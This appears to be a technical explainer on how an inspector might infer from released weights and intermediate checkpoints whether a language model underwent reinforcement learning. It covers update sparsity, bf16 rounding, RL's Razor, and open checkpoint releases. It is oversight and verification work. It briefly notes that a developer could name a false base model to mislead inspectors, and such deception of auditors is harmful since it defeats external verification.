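# Inferring from a model's weights and checkpoints whether it was trained by reinforcement learning

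## What an inspector wants to know and what a set of weights contains

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions or carry out tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one method of post-training. In RL, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

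Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model without reinforcement learning (RL), or that it used RL but not on agentic tasks, which are multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools or acts in an environment. An inspector has a copy of the weights and wants to know whether the declaration is true.

Proposals to build AI without agency give an inspector one reason to ask whether a model was trained by RL. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires affordances (the means to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence together, and that removing any one would remove most of the risk of losing control. They say a language model that has only learned to model human text is not goal-directed,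 but typically becomes so through instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. Their long-term plan is therefore to train from scratch, partly to avoid the risks they attribute to RL.

Anyone certifying such a system would want to know that its training included no RL stage, but this would not establish that the system had no goals. Bengio and colleagues grant that a program wrapped around a plain pretrained model can use it to pursue goals by stating them in the prompt. They also name instruction tuning, which often involves no RL, alongside RL as a source of goals. Their short-term plan also involves fine-tuning an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which would inherit the effects of any RL that model had already undergone.

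The other reason is that developers now make public claims about their RL runs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment, with its largest planned RL run still on hold. OpenAI had counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Outsiders had no way to check the pause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, the company did not answer when asked what date the pause began. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) relayed online commenters' suspicion that "paused for safety" could become a cover story for training runs that are going badly, and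 noted that the two are hard to tell apart from outside. If copies of a model's weights from the start and end of the two weeks were identical, outsiders could have concluded that this model had not changed, but not that OpenAI was training no other copy.

### The files and the stages behind them

A released model is a folder of files. Named matrices take up most of the space. Each layer has matrices for attention and for the feed-forward block, and the model also has a table of token vectors and usually a separate output matrix. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 16 gigabytes. Most developers publish in bf16, a 16-bit format with about three significant decimal digits, so very small changes to the weights can be lost in rounding. The folder also contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, often with a template for formatting dialogue and tool calls. A template with slots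 for tool calls shows that the developer expected tool use, which is weak evidence about how the model was trained. The folder does not normally include a record of the training examples, their order or the loss.

One prompt, "What is 17 × 24?", is enough to show how the stages differ.

In pretraining, the prompt might appear on a school worksheet, followed by "What is 18 × 23?" Pretraining raises the probability of whatever comes next in the document, so a base model may well respond to the prompt with another exercise.

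In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody writes a good response, say "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408", to a prompt. Training then raises the probability of exactly those tokens after that prompt.

Preference optimization starts from comparisons, such as an annotator preferring the worked response to a bare "408". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on a fixed set of such pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

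In RL, the model itself generates, say, eight responses. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if it ends in 408 and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the responses that received a 1 more likely. This variant is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RL from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model that developers have fitted to human preferences.

In agentic RL, the multiplication is one step in a larger task. The model opens an order file, finds 17 crates of 24 bottles, calls a calculator and writes the total on an invoice. The reward may come only at the end, if the invoice is right, and the update then covers everything the model generated along the way, including its tool calls.

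Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's response to a prompt, or to match the probability the teacher gives each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token. If the teacher gained its skill through RL, the student can end up behaving like an RL-trained model without any RL of its own, so distillation is a confound.

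### The two updates side by side

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two objectives. For a dataset of $N$ prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$, SFT minimizes the average loss,

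$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

while RL maximizes an expected reward,

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

The resemblance appears once both become a step in the weights. With learning rate $\eta$, a plain gradient step is

$$\Delta\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

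$$\Delta\theta_{\mathrm{RL}} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The second line is the policy gradient. Both steps follow the gradient of the log-probability of some text. SFT takes the text from the dataset and gives every response a weight of 1, while RL uses text the model has just generated and weights it by the reward.

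Practical algorithms refine the weight. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response with the others to the same prompt. If three of the eight responses end in 408, the average reward is 0.375, so a correct response scores 0.625 above it and a wrong one 0.375 below. After division by the standard deviation, about 0.48, the weights are roughly +1.29 and −0.77. RL of this kind therefore also pushes text down, which plain SFT never does directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its weights with the help of a learned value critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, give its objective as

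$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

where $A_t$ is the weight for token $t$ (its "advantage") and $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in one round. Many recipes also subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_0$. The penalty acts on outputs and constrains the weights only indirectly.

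Supervised fine-tuning and RL are hard to tell apart from the weights because both add small numbers to the same matrices, and RL's changes aren't stored separately. The one extra component, PPO's value critic, is seldom released with the model. Any trace of RL would therefore have to be in the statistics of many small updates: how large they were, which weights they changed, and whether the model itself wrote the text used to compute them.

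Jiang and colleagues push the resemblance further and treat SFT as a special case of RL. If the model samples a response and receives the reward

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{I}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero unless the response matches the dataset's response $y^*$ exactly, then the probability of sampling $y^*$ cancels the denominator and the SFT step comes out. The algebra is sound, but as a definition it would be useless to an inspector, because every fine-tuned model would count as RL-trained. It also describes a procedure nobody could run. A response of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, would turn up about once in $10^{15}$ samples. SFT gets there by reading the text from a file.

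### Four questions and the access each one needs

"Was this model trained by RL?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

| Question | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Which base model does this one descend from? | The final weights and the weights of every candidate base |
| What did post-training change? | The final weights and the true base weights |
| Did RL make the change? | Both of these, plus checkpoints from between the stages, or failing that a set of comparison models with known training |
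| Was the RL agentic? | All of the above, plus the means to run the model on tasks with tools, and ideally records of the training tasks |

The order of the questions matters because an early mistake makes the later answers unreliable. An inspector who subtracts the wrong base model's weights will measure a large but meaningless change, and a developer could deliberately name the wrong base.

Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from between the stages matter because of simple addition. For a model that went through SFT, then preference optimization, then RL, each weight matrix satisfies

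$$W_{\mathrm{final}} - W_{\mathrm{base}} = \Delta W_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{pref}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{RL}}.$$

The two endpoints give only the sum of the updates, and infinitely many triples of matrices add up to it. A large SFT update can completely hide a small RL update. This situation is common, since Jin and colleagues describe warming a model up with SFT and then starting RL from the SFT checkpoint as the standard pipeline. An inspector who has that checkpoint can isolate the RL stage by subtraction. Otherwise, the inspector has to infer it from what RL and SFT updates usually look like, and that inference can sometimes be wrong.

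Outsiders' access to this material varies a great deal. The public can download open-weight models, sometimes with the base and occasionally with checkpoints from between the stages. Ordinary users can at most run closed models. Embedded assessors, who work inside the company for a time, fall somewhere in between. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside organizations in November 2026 offered resources including checkpoints, source code and training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes narrower terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR may sample relevant checkpoints of OpenAI's largest RL run and see rollouts, the transcripts of the model's attempts. "Sampling" a checkpoint most naturally means running it, which an assessor can do without being able to subtract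 one checkpoint's matrices from another's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR promises "employee-like access" but excludes model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Without the architecture, an assessor may not know which matrix does what, which makes it hard to compare weights.

Limits on scope can restrict an assessor as much as limits on depth. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) recounts that Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, another of the four organizations, complained in December 2026 that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to the RL run, one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Whoever is right, an assessor who sees a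 single RL run can learn a great deal about it and still not know whether there were others.

### Where reinforcement learning begins

Whether a test for RL gives the right answer depends on how RL is defined, and researchers define it differently. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term for online RL, in which the model learns from responses it generates during training, but acknowledge that others also count offline RL, which learns from a fixed dataset. Three common methods are borderline cases.

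Whether DPO counts as RL depends on whether one classifies methods by their derivation or by what happens during training. DPO is derived from the same goal as RL from human feedback, a high reward with a KL penalty, but the derivation ends in a loss over fixed pairs of responses. Someone who looks only at the training process will not call it RL, because the model need not generate anything and nobody computes a reward.

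Rejection sampling is harder to classify. Suppose the developer samples eight responses to "What is 17 × 24?", keeps the three that end in 408 and runs ordinary SFT on them. The training code contains only the SFT loss, but for a single prompt the first expected step points in the same direction as the policy gradient with a 0-or-1 reward. The step is longer by a factor of one over the success rate, here 8/3. GRPO's negative weights for wrong responses do not cleanly separate the methods, because subtracting the group average mostly reduces noise and leaves the expected direction for that prompt unchanged. The methods differ in how recently the responses were sampled. If the developer samples once and trains for a thousand steps, the text soon stops being what the current model would generate. Sampling again before every step makes the procedure effectively RL, but there is no natural number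 of steps between samplings that divides the two cases.

On-policy distillation meets half of the usual description. The student generates the text, as in RL, but the score comes from a teacher's probabilities and has nothing to do with whether the invoice was right. Formally, one can put

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

into the policy gradient above and obtain a step that pulls the student toward the teacher. A developer could run this on RL software and truthfully say that the model never received a reward for succeeding at a task.

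Hybrid methods further blur the line between SFT and RL. Jiang and colleagues describe some that apply the SFT loss to the opening of a response and the RL loss to the model's own continuation, and others that switch between the two losses depending on how well the model is doing. They also see published work converging on mixed pipelines, so a yes-or-no answer may fit fewer models over time.

Which test results count as errors depends on the definition of reinforcement learning. If some property of the weights appears whenever a model trains on its own text, a test for that property will also flag fresh rejection sampling and on-policy distillation. Whether those are false alarms depends on what the developer promised. To be worth testing, a declaration would have to say who generated the training text, how recently, and what scored it. From here on, "reinforcement learning" means only training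 on the model's own current outputs, weighted by a reward. The term excludes DPO, rejection sampling and on-policy distillation, which are referred to by name.

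## Why reinforcement learning might leave its own mark on the weights

RL, in the narrow sense adopted above, combines the model's own fresh text with a reward. A mark left by RL itself would have to come from one of these two. Most RL runs may also share features that aren't part of RL, such as small training steps. A mark left by small steps would appear in most RL-trained models but could still mislead an inspector, because a developer can also take small steps in SFT.

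*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed theory. It aims to explain why RL with verifiable rewards seems to leave many of a model's stored weights untouched while SFT changes nearly all of them. According to its Three-Gate Theory, each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. The structure of the pretrained matrices then directs this small change mostly away from each matrix's strongest directions. Finally, bf16 storage hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

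### From a small change in outputs to a small change in weights

The theory measures a change in outputs by the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as $p$ favours responses that $q$ makes unlikely. Zhu and colleagues treat an RL step as an attempt to match an improved version of some reference distribution $q$, the simplest choice being the current model's own. To get the improved version, multiply the probability of each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how gently the reward acts, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Call the result $\tilde q_\beta$. A small enough step from $\theta$ to $\theta^+$ then satisfies

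$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\;\le\;(1+o(1))\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde q_\beta\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

So the step moves the outputs no further than the distance to the improved distribution, up to a correction that vanishes for small steps.

Some recipes drop the KL penalty ($\beta$). DAPO, a variant of GRPO, can rely on clipping alone. If clipping kept every token's probability ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, the divergence would be of order $\epsilon^2$ for small steps. Clipping doesn't strictly enforce that limit, but in a DAPO run without the penalty, Zhu and colleagues saw the divergence from the starting model rise steadily but not uncontrollably.

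The next result goes from outputs to weights. If one step changes the outputs by at most $K$, then

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}\,(1+o(1)),\qquad\text{provided } F(\theta)\succeq\mu I \text{ on the update subspace.}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. For small $\Delta\theta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. The proviso requires this sensitivity to be at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction the update uses.

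The bound depends heavily on $\mu$. With $K=0.01$, it is 0.14 if $\mu=1$ and 141 if $\mu$ is one in a million. Moving the weights in some directions doesn't affect the outputs at all. In an attention layer, for example, one can rotate the value matrix and undo the rotation in the output matrix, which changes the weights a lot but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. A limit on the change in outputs therefore limits the change in weights only if the update stays out of such directions, which is an unproven assumption of the theory. This assumption is also in some tension with the next part of the theory, in which RL updates favour low-curvature directions. The outputs respond weakly in those directions, so $\mu$ is small and the bound is loosest there.

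Little of this is particular to RL. The quadratic formula holds for any small step, including an SFT step, and the proofs assume the step is small. RL differs in its target, $\tilde q_\beta$, which reweights responses that the model already gives, while SFT may pull toward text the model would hardly ever write. But an inspector never sees a single step, and over a thousand steps the bound allows a thousand times as much total movement, so on its own it predicts little about a finished checkpoint.

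### Where a small change goes

One can break any weight matrix into pairs of directions (its singular vectors), each with a strength (its singular value, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$). The pairs with the largest singular values are the principal directions. Write $W_0$ for the matrix before training, $W_+=W_0+\Delta W$ for the matrix after a step, and $\gamma_k=\sigma_k(W_0)-\sigma_{k+1}(W_0)$ for the gap below the $k$-th singular value. Zhu and colleagues apply a theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972:

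$$\sin\phi_k\;\le\;\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k},$$

where $\phi_k$ is the largest angle through which the top $k$ output-side directions turn. In words, the sine of that angle is at most the update's own largest singular value divided by the gap. The same bound holds for the input side. The KL budget in turn limits the numerator to $\sqrt{2\delta_W/\mu_W}$, where $\delta_W$ is this matrix's share of the budget and $\mu_W$ is its own version of $\mu$. If the gap is 0.5 and the update's largest singular value is 0.05, the top directions turn by less than 6 degrees. If two neighbouring singular values are almost equal, the bound allows any angle.

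Wedin's theorem applies to any small $\Delta W$, whether it comes from RL, SFT or random noise. It also doesn't show that the update avoids the principal directions. For example, an update that only strengthens the top direction slightly lies entirely along that direction without rotating it, so it satisfies the bound.

Zhu and colleagues make a separate argument that RL updates avoid the principal directions of a pretrained matrix. They argue that a step with a small KL budget "naturally favors" low-curvature directions, and that the principal directions have high curvature. Measuring curvature directly required too much computation, so they used a proxy, the weights that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from its top $k$ directions alone. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether RL updates avoid those weights more than SFT updates do, which has to be measured on released checkpoints.

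Zhu and colleagues also tested what causes this pattern. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated matrices or shuffled attention heads in ways that left the model's outputs unchanged, then trained the model by RL. They compared the weights that changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the update. The result does show that which weights change depends on the matrix and not only on the training data. But shuffling the heads also moves the weights that RL would have changed, so the overlap at the old positions would fall even if training worked exactly as before. And because they ran the experiment only with RL, it can't show that SFT's footprint depends any less on the matrix.

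When Zhu and colleagues examined released models beyond mathematics and code, they found the same pattern in six agents and in two models trained with preference optimization, one with DPO and one with a related method, SimPO. They read this as confirmation that the pattern extends across RL post-training. Under the narrower definition used here, DPO is not RL, so the DPO model counts as a false alarm for the test.

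### What bf16 hides

A bf16 number has 7 bits for its fractional part, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of about 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}\approx0.0156$ and $2^{-5}\approx0.0313$, so the bf16 values around it are spaced $2^{-13}$, or about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, apart. Because rounding goes to the nearest value, a weight that starts on a bf16 value must move by more than half that spacing, about $6\times10^{-5}$, before the stored number changes.

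Most developers train with the Adam optimizer, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its typical size. Each step is therefore roughly as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. The weight needs about 20 steps in the same direction to show a change at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, and about 4 at $2\times10^{-5}$.

The steps add up only if the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights. Mixed-precision training does this with 32-bit "master" weights, and the model computes with a version rounded to bf16. If training uses only bf16, rounding discards each small step, so our weight would never move at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. The same RL recipe can therefore leave different traces depending on a software setting.

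Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect step by step. An RL system has to keep sending new weights to the machines that generate responses, and they wanted to save bandwidth by sending only the weights that had changed. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same in a given step, because most updates were too small to change the stored value. At this learning rate, rounding tends to erase a typical single update to any weight larger in magnitude than about $7.7\times10^{-4}$, and between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in these models are larger than that.

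The share of weights that change depends as much on the number format as on the optimizer. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that more than 99.4% of a 30-billion-parameter model's 32-bit master weights changed between synchronizations, but only about 0.6% of its bf16 weights did. For the same GRPO run, 2.4% changed in FP16, a 16-bit format with a finer fractional part, and 0.07% in the coarser FP8. They also compared five kinds of RL. Agentic RL left 99.30% of the bf16 weights unchanged per step, and the other four left 99.39% or 99.40% unchanged, a difference far too small to distinguish a model trained as an agent from one trained on mathematics.

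In this explanation, the sparsity of the updates depends mainly on the learning rate. Reward plays no part, and on-policy text matters little. When Miahi and Belilovsky let the model train on responses up to 31 steps old, more than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same per step. RL is often unstable at high learning rates (their runs broke down above about $5\times10^{-6}$), so RL developers usually choose lower rates than SFT developers do. Sparse updates would therefore be common in RL but weak evidence that a model was trained with it.

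A rough calculation shows that step size alone can give an inspector two runs with very different sparsity in their weight changes, even if neither run learned anything. If the gradient on the weight near 0.02 is pure noise, its steps wander instead of accumulating. After 400 steps at $3\times10^{-6}$, the weight will typically lie about $6\times10^{-5}$ from its starting point (the step size times the square root of 400), and its stored value will be unchanged in roughly 69% of cases. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the typical distance is $4\times10^{-4}$, and the stored value will be unchanged in about 12% of cases.

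Zhu and colleagues accept that sparsity is a superficial effect, but they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation because their software accumulates gradients and keeps the optimizer's records in 32 bits. That doesn't seem to follow, since the noise calculation also assumes 32-bit accumulation, and most stored values still don't change. Noise does not explain their finding that separate RL runs from one base model change many of the same weights. Weight size may explain part of this overlap, since bf16 values lie closer together near zero and the same weights are small at the start of every run.

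If the rounding account is right, an inspector who compares a bf16 release with its true base should find many identical weights after any short training run at a low learning rate. The inspector should find almost none if the developer publishes the 32-bit weights.

### RL's Razor

The KL bound covers a single step. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that, over a whole training run, on-policy training tends to find a solution to the new task whose output probabilities are close to the starting model's, out of all the possible solutions.

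Suppose the starting model, given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" again, answers correctly three times in eight. The closest distribution to the starting model that always gives a correct answer keeps the model's correct responses in their old proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the starting model is $\log(8/3)$, about 0.98. Suppose SFT instead teaches one particular 50-token worked answer, and the starting model gave each of its tokens probability one half. A model that always produced this answer would also answer 408 every time, but its divergence would be $50\log 2$, about 35. RL tends toward the nearer solution because it can only reinforce what the model samples, and the model would practically never sample that exact 50-token answer.

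Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, RL improved performance on the new task with little loss on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT improved it but weakened old skills. The divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 for the language models and 0.96 in a small image-classification task. To find out which part of RL was responsible, they also tried an on-policy method that rewards correct responses without penalizing wrong ones. It also kept the divergence small, which suggests that the cause is training on the model's own text.

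Two of their controls limit what an inspector can infer from this. In the image task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than RL. A model trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. That balance depends on the distribution the model learns, and RL is one way to reach a distribution close to the starting model's. Rejection sampling from the starting model is another, since it gives exactly the nearest distribution in the example above.

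RL's Razor traces an effect to an ingredient of RL, but that effect is on the model's outputs. The paper predicts that an inspector who runs both checkpoints on the RL task will find that they give similar probabilities and that older skills are intact. The inspector has to know or guess the task. The paper predicts very little about the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the size of the weight change, its sparsity or the rank of the gradients predicted forgetting, and none did consistently.

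### One bit per response

The remaining argument concerns how much information the reward supplies. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares SFT and policy-gradient methods on this point. In SFT the model can learn from every token of an example, and a language model's loss on typical data is around one bit per token. In a policy-gradient method, a response of several thousand tokens may receive a single number as its reward.

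The formal version is short. Write the update from one response as $G=S\cdot A$, where $S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $A$ is the advantage. Once the training history is fixed, $S$ depends only on the text the model happened to sample and contains no information about the reward function $R$. Hence

$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\;\le\;H(A)\;\lesssim\;\log B,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, and none if every response fails.

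In one of the company's experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each gave at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per response. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, freezes each matrix $W$ and trains only a product of two thin matrices that it adds to $W$. Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable numbers, and in these RL experiments it did as well as training every weight. At one bit per response, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million responses.

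The argument shows that a low-rank update would be enough for RL, but it gives no particular reason to expect ordinary training to find one, so an inspector cannot count on RL updates being low-rank. The limit applies only to information about the reward, while $S$ also contains the random details of the sampled text, which move nearly every 32-bit weight. Low information content is also not unique to RL. A thousand SFT examples of 50 tokens each hold about 50,000 bits, far fewer than that RL run, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA also matched full training on small and medium SFT datasets. The post cautions that one bit per response may be true only of policy-gradient methods. If the developer trained with LoRA, each matrix's update is low-rank by construction, whatever the data.

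A more defensible prediction is that an inspector could replace the weight update from an RL run with a much simpler one and lose little of the new skill. Testing this takes more training and a way to measure the skill, and a small SFT run could also produce a positive result.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts predict the same results for a typical RL run, so such a run can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for less common combinations of data and step size. The table gives the predictions for runs of similar, moderate length that start from the same model and end in a bf16 release.

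| Training run | Many stored weights unchanged (rounding) | Outputs close to the starting model (RL's Razor) | At most about one bit per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL at $3\times10^{-6}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SFT on outside text at $3\times10^{-6}$ | Yes | Not in general | No |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers at $2\times10^{-5}$ | No | Yes, unless it overfits | Yes |
| On-policy distillation at $3\times10^{-6}$ | Yes | Only if the teacher is close | No |

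The table has no column for the claim that RL avoids principal directions, because the Three-Gate Theory doesn't derive what SFT would do with equally small steps. The two SFT rows are the most useful to test. If rounding and step size produce the sparsity, slow SFT on outside text will change about as few weights as RL does, and fast SFT on the model's own answers will change more. If on-policy text produces it, the results will be reversed.

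## Open models that release checkpoints from every training stage

Testing these predictions requires models with a documented training history and, ideally, weights from before and after each stage. A few developers publish both. Their models are the closest an inspector can get to ground truth, although the inspector must still trust the developer about how most of the checkpoints were trained.

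### The families

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released the most such models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models released with weights from every stage, checkpoints from within the stages, training data, code and logs. Two earlier Ai2 families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, went through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. OLMo 2 starts from Ai2's own base model and Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1.

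Outsiders can check a checkpoint's label by rerunning the training stage with the published code. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of whether one can tell that a text was in a model's training data, reran OLMo 2's SFT, DPO and two RLVR stages from Ai2's scripts. The only changes to the code were to keep the intermediate checkpoints and fix a timestamp in a folder name. The DPO stage ran for 2,905 steps, as in Ai2's log.

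Other developers publish one checkpoint per stage. *Coopshift* (2026), which studies how post-training affects cooperation between language models, uses 21 such checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven lineages. Four of the aligned checkpoints (Olmo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2 and Zephyr) were trained with DPO and had no RL in the narrow sense. The other three, which did have RL, are from InternLM2 (online RL from human feedback), DeepSeekMath (GRPO) and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, which starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base.

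In "zero" RL, the developer skips SFT and starts RL from the base model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero this way from DeepSeek-V3-Base and released both. SimpleRL-Zoo, an academic project, did the same with ten smaller base models from several companies. For ProRL, NVIDIA instead ran unusually long RL on a model DeepSeek had already distilled. EvoLM, another academic project, trained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used EvoLM's checkpoints to follow PPO runs over time.

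Agentic RL is the rarest type of training in these releases. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (Raj, Maan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Gnani.AI trained with GRPO in four environments, including a workplace assistant that uses tools. Gnani.AI released the model after 40 RL steps, but has not released a second RL run from the same SFT checkpoint. Outsiders can't isolate the RL update unless the company also publishes that SFT checkpoint.

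In the table, a dash marks a detail that the works named here leave open.

| Family | Parameters | Stages released | RL algorithm | SFT and DPO learning rates | Steps within or between stages | Agentic RL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, RL; zero RL at 7B | GRPO variant | SFT $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$; DPO $7\times10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Yes | No |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | PPO; GRPO at 32B | DPO $2\times10^{-6}$ at 32B | Kept in an outside rerun | No |
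| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RL, on Llama 3.1 | PPO | – | – | No |
| DeepSeekMath | 7B | Base, SFT, RL | GRPO | – | – | No |
| InternLM2 | 7B | Base, SFT, RL | Online RL from human feedback | – | – | No |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 8B | SFT, RL, on Qwen3 | RL from human feedback, among others | – | Yes | – |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero | 671B | Base, RL | GRPO | No such stage | – | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.5B to 32B | RL, on ten existing bases | GRPO | No such stage | – | No |
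| EvoLM | 1B, 4B | Base, SFT, RL | PPO | – | Yes | No |
| ProRL | 1.5B | RL, on a distilled Qwen model | GRPO variant | – | – | No |
| Gnani.AI's model | 30B (3B active) | RL | GRPO variant | SFT $5\times10^{-7}$ at peak | – | One environment of four |

A test for RL training also needs models that had no RL, especially ones that behave as if they had. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists four such models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek distilled them by SFT on 800,000 samples curated with its RL-trained model R1. Their base models are public (three from Qwen and one from Llama), and DeepSeek's documentation reports no RL stage for the distilled models.

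### Olmo 3, stage by stage

A pair of checkpoints is clean if exactly one stage of training separates them. The 7B Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, has three clean pairs.

The first pair is the base model and the Think SFT checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on 45.4 billion tokens in batches of a million, or about 45,000 steps, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Most of the example responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both trained by RL. The SFT checkpoint had no RL itself but was trained to imitate the reasoning of models that did, which makes it a hard negative.

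The second pair isolates DPO. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected ones, so Olmo wrote neither. Training used 150,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,170 steps. The learning rate rose to a peak of $8\times10^{-8}$ and then fell linearly, averaging half the peak. Even if every step moved a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, the total change would be about $4.7\times10^{-5}$, less than the $6\times10^{-5}$ needed to alter a weight near 0.02 in bf16. Almost all weights of that size or larger should therefore be unchanged, even though the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 69.6 to 74.6. An inspector who took unchanged weights as a sign of RL would probably mistake this DPO training for RL.

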